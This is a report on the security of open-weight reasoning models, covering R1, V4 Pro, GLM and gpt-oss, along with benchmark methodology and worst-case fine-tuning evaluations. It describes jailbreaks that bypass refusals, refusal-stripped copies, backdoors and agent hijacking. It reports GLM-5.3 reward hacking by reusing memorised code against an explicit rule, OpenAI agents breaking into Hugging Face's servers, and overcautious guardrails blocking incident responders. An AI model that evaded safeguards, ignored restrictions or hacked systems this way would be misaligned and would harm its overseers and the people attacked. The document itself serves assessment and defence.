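# Security of open-weight reasoning models: assessing them before release and before use

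## Open-weight reasoning models and who controls them after release

An open-weight reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, and whose weights anyone can download. People who download the weights can run the model on their own machines, alter it and share it, and the developer has no technical means of stopping them.

Such models became widely known in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published one called R1. OpenAI's o1, the best-known reasoning model at the time, was closed, meaning that it stayed on OpenAI's servers and users reached it through a service. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports similar scores for the two models on several public tests. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on a single attempt and o1 solved 79.2%. On the programming-contest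 site Codeforces, R1 outranked 96.3% of human competitors and o1 outranked 96.6%. R1 trailed o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and by a wide margin on short factual questions (30.1% against 47.0%). DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because it had trouble reaching the o1 service from mainland China, so small differences mean little.

According to Fortune (2025), researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a safeguard test of R1 on 31 January, measuring how often the model complies with requests it should refuse. They drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests, and used an automated program to look for a way past the model's refusals on each. R1 blocked none of the 50. The test cost less than $50. The trade publication Capacity reports that the same attack succeeded 26% of the time against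 o1 and 36% against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. R1 was less of an outlier than the headlines suggested, since Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an 'F' in Safety From Researchers* gives a failure rate of 96% for Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta.

Fifty prompts is a small sample, but the attack's success on all fifty is still informative. If its true success rate were below 94%, a result like this would occur less than one time in twenty. Cisco's explanation for the result has weaker support. The researchers suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms", but they compared finished models and never varied the training, so the test cannot distinguish this explanation from the possibility that DeepSeek put less effort into refusals. DeepSeek did put in some effort, as the R1 paper describes a set of 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe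 or unsafe. Cisco also measured whether the model went along with a request, not whether its answer would help anyone do harm. *Security Stress Test*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the weakness persisted in a later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where low-skill attackers got past the safeguards 98–100% of the time.

### Weights, reasoning traces and the word "open"

The weights of a model are the numbers it learned in training. R1 has 671 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights, and uses about 37 billion for each word or part of a word it produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the hardware to run them has a working model. They can also continue training it to change how it behaves.

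A reasoning model differs from an ordinary chatbot mainly in how its developer trained it. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, only for giving a correct final answer and for putting its intermediate work between markers that separate it from the answer. The text between the markers is called the reasoning trace, and DeepSeek did not prescribe what it should look like. Over thousands of training steps, the model's responses grew longer, and it began to check its results and revisit its mistakes.

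Reasoning traces matter for security because they can hold material that the final answer leaves out. When DeepSeek ran R1 on HarmBench without any outside filter, the model's safety score was 58.0 with the trace hidden and 35.0 with it shown, where a higher score is safer. DeepSeek attributes much of R1's poor showing on the benchmark to requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics, which makes the scores less alarming but doesn't remove the gap between them. A company that runs a model as a service can hide the trace from its users, but anyone running the weights sees all of it.

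"Open-weight" is a narrower claim than "open-source". In the glossary of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call a model open-weight if the public can download its weights. They reserve "open source" for a release of the essential components, such as weights, code, training data and documentation, on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share them, though they note that people still disagree about which components are required. DeepSeek calls R1 open-source because of its very permissive MIT licence, but the company described its training data without publishing it. Outsiders can therefore test R1's behaviour freely but cannot inspect the data it was trained on.

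### Which safeguards survive a change of hands

Developers use two kinds of safeguards to protect models. Model-level safeguards are trained into the weights, so that the model tends to refuse certain requests. System-level safeguards run outside the model and include input and output filters, checks on account holders, and abuse monitoring. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the model-level safeguards.

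DeepSeek tested how much the filter on its official service reduces unsafe answers from R1. The service compares each user's query with a list of sensitive terms. When a query matches, the service sends the exchange to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, which checks it against eleven written standards, and the system can then retract the reply. For the test, DeepSeek wrote 1,120 questions on sensitive subjects, half in Chinese and half in English, and combined them with attack templates from a collection of 2,232. Under attack, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time without the filter and 4.3% of the time with it.

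The developer produced these numbers itself, using another AI model as the judge. The templates came from a fixed collection, whereas a determined attacker would adapt to the filter. The filter was also blunt, with 87.3% of the attacked questions ending in a refusal. Even so, the drop from 85.9% to 4.3% is far too large to be explained by the scoring. Nearly all of the protection that users of DeepSeek's service had against these attacks came from software that is not in the download. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges this and advises anyone who offers the model as a service to build a similar filter.

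How much protection remains depends on who is running the model, and which copy.

| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Model-level safeguards | System-level safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | Intact | The developer's filters, account checks and monitoring |
| Third-party host | A cloud or hosting company | Intact, if the host runs the original weights | The host's own, if it has any |
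| Self-hosting | The organisation using the model | Intact, if the file is the original | Only what the organisation adds |
| Modified copy | Anyone | Possibly weakened or gone | Only what that person chooses to add |

"Intact" is a modest word here. It means as good as the developer made them, which for R1 under attack was not good.

Third-party hosting is common because the weights are public. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* points out that any company with servers can offer the model to customers, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialist firms such as Together AI and Fireworks. Two hosts can sell the same model under the same name but run quite different filters around it. An organisation that hosts the model itself starts with no filters. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint guidance paper, summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI,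 more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that such organisations may have to supply controls that a provider would otherwise handle.

Modified copies are the hardest case, partly because a user may not know that a copy has been modified. People retrain models for a speciality, merge them, or compress them to fit smaller machines, all for ordinary reasons. According to the guidance, any of these changes can weaken the built-in protections without affecting task performance, so a buyer who tests only task performance would not notice. Other people remove the refusals on purpose. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated", the usual word for such copies, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. That number counts uploads and doesn't show how many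 people run them or for what.

### Why publication cannot be undone

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. After outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. Later that year, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which was later downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face. If evaluators had found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could have stopped offering the weights, but it could not have changed or withdrawn copies people had already downloaded.

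Patching fails for a similar reason. A developer can publish corrected weights, but each holder of the old ones decides whether to switch, and someone who downloaded the model to misuse it has good reason not to. The developer also loses the ability to monitor how people use the model. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It had banned and reported the accounts, and it used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic could do this because the requests passed through its own systems, whereas requests to a self-hosted model never reach the developer. Casper and colleagues add that it is hard for researchers to establish even where a model has spread and what people do with it.

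Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, but developers keep some control afterward. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that halting downloads can slow a model's spread, and that offering a safer replacement can make a harmful model obsolete sooner. Developers can also stage the release, giving limited access first and observing the results before they publish the weights, and this is the only one of these measures that comes early enough to prevent a mistake.

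### What open weights offer

The first attraction of open-weight models is privacy. An organisation that runs the model on its own machines can keep its prompts, and any confidential material in them, away from AI companies. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) lists data privacy, lower cost and greater control as the reasons organisations adopt these models. The privacy depends on who runs the model, however, and someone who uses R1 through DeepSeek's own service sends every prompt to DeepSeek even though the model's weights are open.

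Competition between hosts makes open-weight models cheaper to use. A closed model has one seller, or a few that its developer has chosen, while a dozen companies can offer the same open-weight model. The Manhattan Institute argues that this pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Self-hosting can still be expensive, because a model of R1's size needs serious hardware and the safeguards in the table's last column also cost money. DeepSeek also published smaller models, trained on R1's output, that need much less hardware. Another benefit is that users can adapt open-weight models. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, which argues for openness, mentions that the film-maker Ben Affleck used open-weight models with his own dataset on a recent project.

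Open weights give researchers access that is hard to get any other way. A scientist who holds the weights can look inside the model, alter it and measure what changes, and can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same file. Casper and colleagues, in a paper otherwise about the difficulties of open-weight models, acknowledge that R1's release let independent safety researchers do this with a model close to the frontier. The same access lets outsiders test open-weight models thoroughly, and some of the embarrassing results come from that testing.

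A developer cannot recall an open-weight model that proves dangerous, but it also cannot withdraw a useful one, raise its price or change its behaviour overnight. Hugging Face benefited from having such models available in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. CBS News reports that when its staff tried to investigate with advanced closed models, the safety guardrails on Claude Opus and Fable blocked the reverse engineering as an attack, so the company turned to open-weight models. This is a single incident, but it shows that safety refusals can also obstruct people responding to an attack. In July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need capable models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes that openness makes safeguards easier to develop.

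### Five concerns and two decisions

These models raise several kinds of security concerns, which affect different people. Public debate focuses mostly on misuse, in which a stranger downloads the model, removes its refusals and uses it to carry out a cyberattack or develop a weapon. The victims may never have used the model, and well-meaning users could not have protected them by being careful.

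The remaining four concerns face the organisation that wants to use the model. Someone may have tampered with the file between the developer and the download, and it may carry a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Data may leak through a host, a log or the reasoning trace. If the organisation connects the model to tools, so that its output sends e-mails or runs code, the model becomes an agent. An attacker can then plant instructions in a document or web page for the agent to read and obey, which is called agent hijacking. An agent may also overstep its instructions with no attacker involved. Most of these concerns apply to closed models too (the agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's own), but with open weights the job of guarding against them moves from the provider to whoever runs the model.

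Release and deployment are separate decisions. *Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on access to generative AI, draws on earlier work that distinguishes release, which makes a model's components available, from deployment, where the effects on people arise. The developer decides on release, usually alone. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, observes that no shared standards guide the choice, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which surveys the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, finds the same. OpenAI, for instance, used its own judgment when it delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing. The developer has to consider every possible user, including the worst, and marginal risk, which is the harm a release would add beyond what existing models and tools already allow.

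An organisation deciding whether to deploy an open-weight model has a smaller problem than a developer deciding whether to release one, and more control over it. It can choose the copy, the host, the filters and the tools, and it can reverse its decision later. It needs evidence about the specific copy it will run, in the setting where it will run it. A developer's assurances about the original weights provide only part of that evidence, and a high mathematics score provides almost none.

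## What capability benchmarks show and what they leave untested

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored by how many a model completes. These scores made DeepSeek's R1 famous, and they are a sensible way to test whether a model is good at mathematics or programming. But they depend heavily on who picks the tasks, as they did for V4 Pro, a later DeepSeek model.

DeepSeek published the weights of V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks in its technical report, the model looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, two closed models that were then about two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests and found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

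The disagreement is easiest to see test by test. These are some of the results, with the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Benchmark | Task | Access | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Public | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | Public | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | Public | 74 | 79 | 81 |
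| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | Private | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | Semi-private | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | Public | 32 | 46 | 71 |

V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on GPQA Diamond and by 34 on PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and has not published. Part of the difference arises because the best model scores 96% on GPQA Diamond, which limits how far ahead it can be. Comparing PortBench with the public software test is more informative because scores on both are well below the maximum. V4 Pro trails by 7 points on the public test and 34 on PortBench.

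DeepSeek's model may have seen the public tests during training, but the table doesn't establish this. PortBench is secret, but it also tests a different kind of work from SWE-Bench, and V4 Pro also does badly on the hacking challenges, which are public. DeepSeek's report left out all three of the tests with the widest gaps.

The pattern recurred two months later with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scores 91.4% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, against 95.5% for GPT-5.5, and 41.7% on PortBench, against 78.0%. It scores half a point higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond but 19 points lower on PortBench, so someone who saw only the GPQA Diamond results would think the two models were about equally capable.

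### From test scores to a single number

To get from a table of percentages to "eight months behind", CAISI borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and it estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from who got what right. The version it uses has one equation:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns the difference θ − δ into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. The further ability exceeds difficulty, the closer the chance gets to 100%.

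CAISI then reports ability on a points scale like the one used for chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1260, so GPT-5.5 has 10^(460/400), or about 14 times, the odds. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, which is a 93% chance of solving it. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 18.

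The models' scores in the table are often much closer than a fourteenfold difference in odds suggests, because the ratio applies to one task at a time. If V4 Pro solves an easy task 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it 99% of the time. If V4 Pro solves a hard task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it 61% of the time. On a benchmark with equal numbers of these two tasks, V4 Pro would score 50% and GPT-5.5 would score 80%, which is roughly what PortBench shows. On a benchmark with only the easy tasks, their scores would be much closer, as they are on GPQA Diamond.

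The method assumes that every model finds the same tasks hard, and V4 Pro doesn't fit that assumption very well. With 999 points, Opus 4.6 should beat V4 Pro everywhere, but V4 Pro outscores it on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests and on a set of research-level science problems. The single score makes a model that is strong at mathematics and weak at long programming jobs look middling at both. It also depends on CAISI's choice to give equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics). Three mathematics tests, on which V4 Pro nearly matches the leaders, together count for no more than one set of abstract puzzles, on which it doesn't. An organisation that wants a model for mathematics should use the mathematics results and ignore the total.

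### Why estimates of the gap differ

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. This is half of CAISI's figure, and the two estimates were made a few weeks apart.

Some of the difference comes from how catching up is defined. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one index and recalculates it on many reshuffled versions of the data, possibly thousands, to see how much the scores vary.

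It treats an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of those recalculations, a generous rule. If the open-weight model's best estimate had to be higher, the average gap would be six months. The rule matters because the scores have wide uncertainty ranges. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6 on the index, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scores 153.7, which is within that range.

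Epoch and CAISI also measured different things. Epoch averaged over every day from 1 January to 28 May, whereas CAISI dated a single model, V4 Pro. Epoch's average did not include V4 Pro because it had no index score in Epoch's data.

The choice between public and private tests probably matters most. *How far behind are open models* (2026), an analysis by the people who run the private benchmark WeirdML, compares open-weight and closed models on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open-weight model passing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 that R1 passed in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. The recent gap is four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months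 on the private ones. Epoch's and CAISI's figures are therefore each about what one would expect from the tests behind them.

The private figure also has two problems, both of which would exaggerate the gap. Private testers often run Chinese models on outside hosts to keep the questions from the developer, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. CAISI avoided this by running the weights on servers it rented. Some "private" questions have also reached the developers of closed models. OpenAI had access to part of one mathematics benchmark, and testers send the ARC puzzles to closed models through the developers' own services.

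The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI, as a US government body, probably has a political agenda. It notes that Artificial Analysis's index shows a steady gap between American and Chinese models, while CAISI shows a widening one. The suspicion is fair, but it can't explain the eight-month estimate, because the WeirdML group isn't a government body and got much the same result from private tests. CAISI's estimates also aren't always the longer ones. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports an official US estimate of around four months, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the model further behind on Epoch's index of hacking skill.

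Two more estimates are also based on how long ago a closed model reached the same score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to the Artificial Analysis index and matches GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, whereas CAISI matches it with the older GPT-5.2. The most recent figures, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), show how much the estimated gap depends on which open-weight model one picks.

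| Estimate | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available each day | 4 (6 under the stricter rule) |
| *How far behind are open models*, public tests | First to pass each threshold | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models*, private tests | First to pass each threshold | 8–10 |
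| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 (93 days) |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | About 6 (177 days) |

For many buyers, a model eight months behind the frontier may be good enough, and it may cost less. CAISI compared the costs of V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in ability and price, on tasks that both models solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

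### How a score can mislead

Contamination, the best-known problem, occurs when a model's training data contains a benchmark's questions or close copies, so the model can recall answers it was supposed to work out. Developers can also raise a model's score without using the test's questions, by training on similar ones and keeping whatever improves the result. *How far behind are open models* suggests that a mixture of the two may explain the difference between public and private results, but the data can't separate them. The paper also offers a reasonable guess that the same thing happens more mildly with private tests, because developers train on the kinds of task that are easy to mark. If so, the gap on ordinary work would be larger than any benchmark shows.

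Selective reporting can make benchmark results misleading even without contamination. A developer can run twenty tests and publish only the ten best results without saying anything false. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Z.ai published no results for hacking ability, agent hijacking or safeguards. CAISI guarded against selective reporting in its own work by committing to a set of benchmarks before it saw the results. However, one of its charts shows only tests on which V4 Pro lags, so the full table is a better guide than the chart.

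Benchmark scores also depend on the test settings. On the three mathematics tests, CAISI used a short prompt that Z.ai recommends, which asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence rating. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. The best and worst of the five models in CAISI's table are less than 4 points apart on each of these tests, so a change of prompt that has nothing to do with mathematics moves the scores by more than the difference between the models.

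A reasoning model's score also depends on how much the model is allowed to write. Testers usually set a limit for each task, measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. CAISI allowed a million weighted tokens for PortBench and half a million for SWE-Bench Verified. It counts everything the model writes in full but steeply discounts most of what the model reads, so a model that thinks at length runs out sooner than one that reads a lot. Developers choose other limits. The model card for *GLM-5.3* describes runs of up to six hours on some programming tests, and for one of those tests Z.ai ran the model inside Claude Code, a programming tool made by Anthropic. Two scores under the same benchmark name may therefore come from quite different tests. CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than those reported by others, probably for reasons like these.

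Numerical precision is a problem mainly for open-weight models, because whoever runs the weights can store each number in fewer bits, which saves memory but can reduce accuracy. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones because Z.ai appears to serve its own users that way. CAISI checked for gross errors by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test. Those results are weaker evidence about long programming jobs, where small mistakes have more time to accumulate. An organisation that compresses a model further to fit its own hardware would need to test it again.

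CAISI measured the capabilities of the closed models GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview with their system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. This is the right choice for measuring ability, but it favoured the closed models. Ordinary customers get them with the safeguards on, so the results don't compare the products that people can buy.

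### GLM-5.3 and the code it remembered

In October 2026 the AI security company Irregular published a study in which it directly observed GLM-5.3 recalling answers. Researchers more often infer recall from scores. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* describes three separate tests that are easy to confuse.

The first used 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, carry results from one stage into the next and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 at least once and refused none of them. Irregular called this the strongest result it had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model's predecessor did best on short, self-contained problems. Closed models are well ahead. The Straits Times reports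 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another result of twelve out of twelve. The sets of scenarios differed, so the comparison is rough. "At least once" is also a lenient standard, because more attempts give a model more chances to succeed.

In the second test, GLM-5.3 had to find security flaws that the testers had planted in open-source software. Models train on a lot of open-source code, and one that has memorized the original version can spot a change without understanding why it is dangerous. Irregular reviewed transcripts of successful runs, with help from an AI agent, and found that code recalled from memory had contributed to roughly 80% of those runs.

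In some runs the recalled code gave the model an early clue, and in others it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached, so that figure doesn't show that the model would have failed four times out of five without it. No one had told the model not to use its memory, and Irregular had seen closed models do the same. Still, the test was supposed to measure whether a model can discover flaws, and in most of the successes the model also had help from recalled code. Cutting off the internet wouldn't have prevented this, because the code was already in the weights. A company that wants a model to check its own unpublished software can expect less help from memory, and perhaps worse results.

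In the third test, the researchers explicitly forbade GLM-5.3 to output code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular classes this as reward hacking, which means earning a good score by getting around a rule of the task. A grader who checked only the answers would have marked these runs as successes.

The third test is the most important for anyone thinking of using the model, because ignoring an explicit restriction is a fault in itself, whereas recalling familiar code makes a score less accurate. The fault would be much more serious if the restriction protected a payroll database, for example. Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably a model obeys restrictions before they give it wider access, and to monitor its reasoning as well as its actions. Monitoring the reasoning is easier with open weights,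 because the reasoning trace isn't hidden.

### Equal scores, unequal risks

Even a private, uncontaminated benchmark with sensible settings would measure only how often a model succeeds at the tasks it is given. Whether the model is safe to release or use depends on whether it refuses harmful requests, whether it withstands attacks, where its data goes and where the file came from.

A model's resistance to attack, its host's handling of data and the presence of a backdoor can all vary without affecting scores on benchmarks such as GPQA. R1 nearly matched o1 in mathematics, but attacks on it succeeded far more often. A modified copy of a model can keep its scores while its refusals weaken. Two companies can host identical weights and get the same benchmark results, while one stores customers' prompts and the other deletes them. A model with a backdoor will answer benchmark questions normally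 unless one of them happens to contain the trigger.

A higher score can also mean more danger. Cyber is one of the five domains in CAISI's overall rating of V4 Pro and accounts for a fifth of the weight. Greater skill at breaking into computer systems raises a model's rating and may help defenders, but it also makes the model more useful to an attacker who downloads it. More innocent abilities can add risk too. An agent that can work unsupervised for hours is more useful than one that gets stuck after ten minutes, but it can do more damage if it has misunderstood its instructions or is following someone else's.

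### Are better models safer?

Capability may still be a decent guide to security in practice. A model that understands requests better should be better at spotting malicious ones, and a developer that can build a strong model presumably has the resources to make it safe. Some evidence supports this. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, and CAISI found it more resistant to hijacking than the other open-weight models it tested.

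In their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues summarised the results of dozens of language models on ordinary capability benchmarks as a single score per model, then checked how closely results on safety benchmarks followed that score. Results on many safety benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge, followed it closely, while results on others hardly did. More capable models scored as more hazardous on tests of knowledge that could help someone build weapons.

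The paper concludes from the close correlations that many "safety" benchmarks largely measure capability, though the correlations could also mean that some kinds of safety improve automatically with capability. On a truthfulness test, for instance, correct answers earn marks, so a model with more factual knowledge will score higher whether or not it has become more honest. A developer could then present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which is what the paper's title refers to.

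The models in that study are long out of date, but the newer evidence doesn't support the claim overall. DeepSeek's models became far more capable between R1 and V4 Pro, yet in FAR.AI's tests low-skill attackers still got past V4 Pro's safeguards nearly every time. GLM-5.3 can carry out attacks that earlier open-weight models couldn't, and it refused none of the ones Irregular set. GLM-5.2's better resistance to hijacking is some evidence for the claim, but the same assessment found that it never refused when asked to develop working exploits as an agent. These are too few models, under different tests, to estimate a correlation between capability and safety, but they show that a buyer can't infer one from the other. Where the two do rise together, the reason may be that the same well-funded developers work on both. In that case the safety work makes the difference, and a buyer can test for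 it directly.

Another limit of these scores concerns developers more than buyers. CAISI tested every model only with its model-level safeguards in place, so a model that refuses a task scores zero on it, even if it could have done it. For a closed model, the scores may accurately reflect what the public can get. But someone who has downloaded a model's weights can remove the refusals or train the model further on the tasks it did badly on.

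## Estimating the worst a released model could be made to do

Once a model's weights are public, testing it as shipped gives only a lower bound on how far it could be misused. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about zero on a set of long questions about creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. OpenAI then gave a copy further training, which stopped the refusals and made it better at biology, and the copy scored above the 20% or so that human experts reach.

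NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, noted in 2024 that customising a published model usually takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than training a new one, and it expected the difference to grow. Casper and colleagues think that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make removing them laborious.

Developers have often estimated the danger of an open-weight model by reporting how often the released version refuses harmful requests. Current models barely differ on some of these tests. In Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), nine open and closed models all score between 98.0% and 99.8% on StrongREJECT, a common refusal test. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 98.6% on StrongREJECT but only 36.0% on the adversarial part of another test, FORTRESS. Even FORTRESS, the better of the two tests, measures only the released version,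 which a malicious user would modify first.

### How a worst-case evaluation works

Evaluators start by choosing a severe harm that the model might plausibly help with. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cyber, and AI self-improvement. It ran worst-case tests of gpt-oss on biology and cyber. It left out self-improvement because it judged the model too far from a dangerous level for a little more training to matter. Any such choice leaves out some harms. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, a use that biology and cyber tests would not have revealed.

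The evaluators then decide which adversary to assume, since the result holds only for adversaries no stronger than that one. An amateur with one graphics card can do less with the weights than a criminal group with engineers and rented servers. To simulate the assumed adversary, the evaluators keep refusals from lowering the model's score, give the model the tools that adversary would have, and may train it further on the dangerous subject.

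A score obtained this way means little until the evaluators compare it with something. To estimate marginal risk, they compare it with what open-weight models can already do. Ideally they would calculate

added capability = S(new model, modified) − S(best existing open model, modified)

where S is the score on a test of the chosen harm, and both models have had the same effort spent on them. In practice few developers can afford to modify all their rivals' models as well as their own. If they modify only their own, the subtraction will tend to exaggerate what the release adds.

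Comparing an open-weight model with a closed one helps show how close the open-weight model comes to a dangerous level. If a developer has already judged the closed model to be below that level, an open-weight model that scores lower is probably below it too. The closed model's score without refusals is also a rough upper limit on what people can get by tricking it. It overestimates what they can get, because the company can ban them before they finish.

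### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an adversary who has technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers work at OpenAI and used its training system, which is probably better than most attackers could obtain. Their further training cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% without reducing general ability.

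For biology, they also trained the model on specialist material and taught it to use a web browser. They compared it with human experts, with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that doesn't refuse requests, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528 (an update of R1), Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | What it asks | Expert level | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against other open models |
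|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is rarely written down | 80% | One point higher | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a published laboratory procedure | 54% | Lower | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
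| TroubleshootingBench | Find the error in an unpublished laboratory procedure | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Lower | Clearly higher |

The modified model scored below the experts on both tests of laboratory procedures. In the comparison between open models, TroubleshootingBench deserves more weight than the other tests because a model is unlikely to have memorised its answers. Scientists with PhDs wrote it from procedures that they had used themselves and that are not online. gpt-oss beat the other open models on this test even before the extra training, though some of its lead may come from its browser, which the others did not have.

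SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, helped to run four more tests. On average, the modified gpt-oss did about as well on these as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with browsing. "Below o3" is therefore a fair summary of the results from OpenAI's own biology tests, but it slightly understates how well the modified model did on SecureBio's.

The cyber results were much weaker. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles in which finding a hidden piece of text proves success. They tested it on professional-level puzzles held back from training and on five simulated computer networks. The training may have helped slightly with the puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error, and the model did no better than o3 on any test. On the simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints.

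The shipped model had never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals didn't improve its performance on them. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon, which training on hacking puzzles doesn't obviously fix. The other methods the researchers tried added four percentage points at most. Repeated attempts would help more, and they estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

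In August 2025 these results supported the fairly narrow conclusion that an adversary like the one assumed could probably not raise gpt-oss to what OpenAI calls High capability, which in biology means giving "meaningful counterfactual uplift to novice actors" who want to create a known threat. The results gave weaker support to the claim that the release would add little to what other open models offered. The researchers had not modified those other models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, but they still concluded that it might add a small amount of biological capability. They called the marginal risk small and the measurements noisy. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached High, and the company published the weights.

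### What the outside reviewers could check

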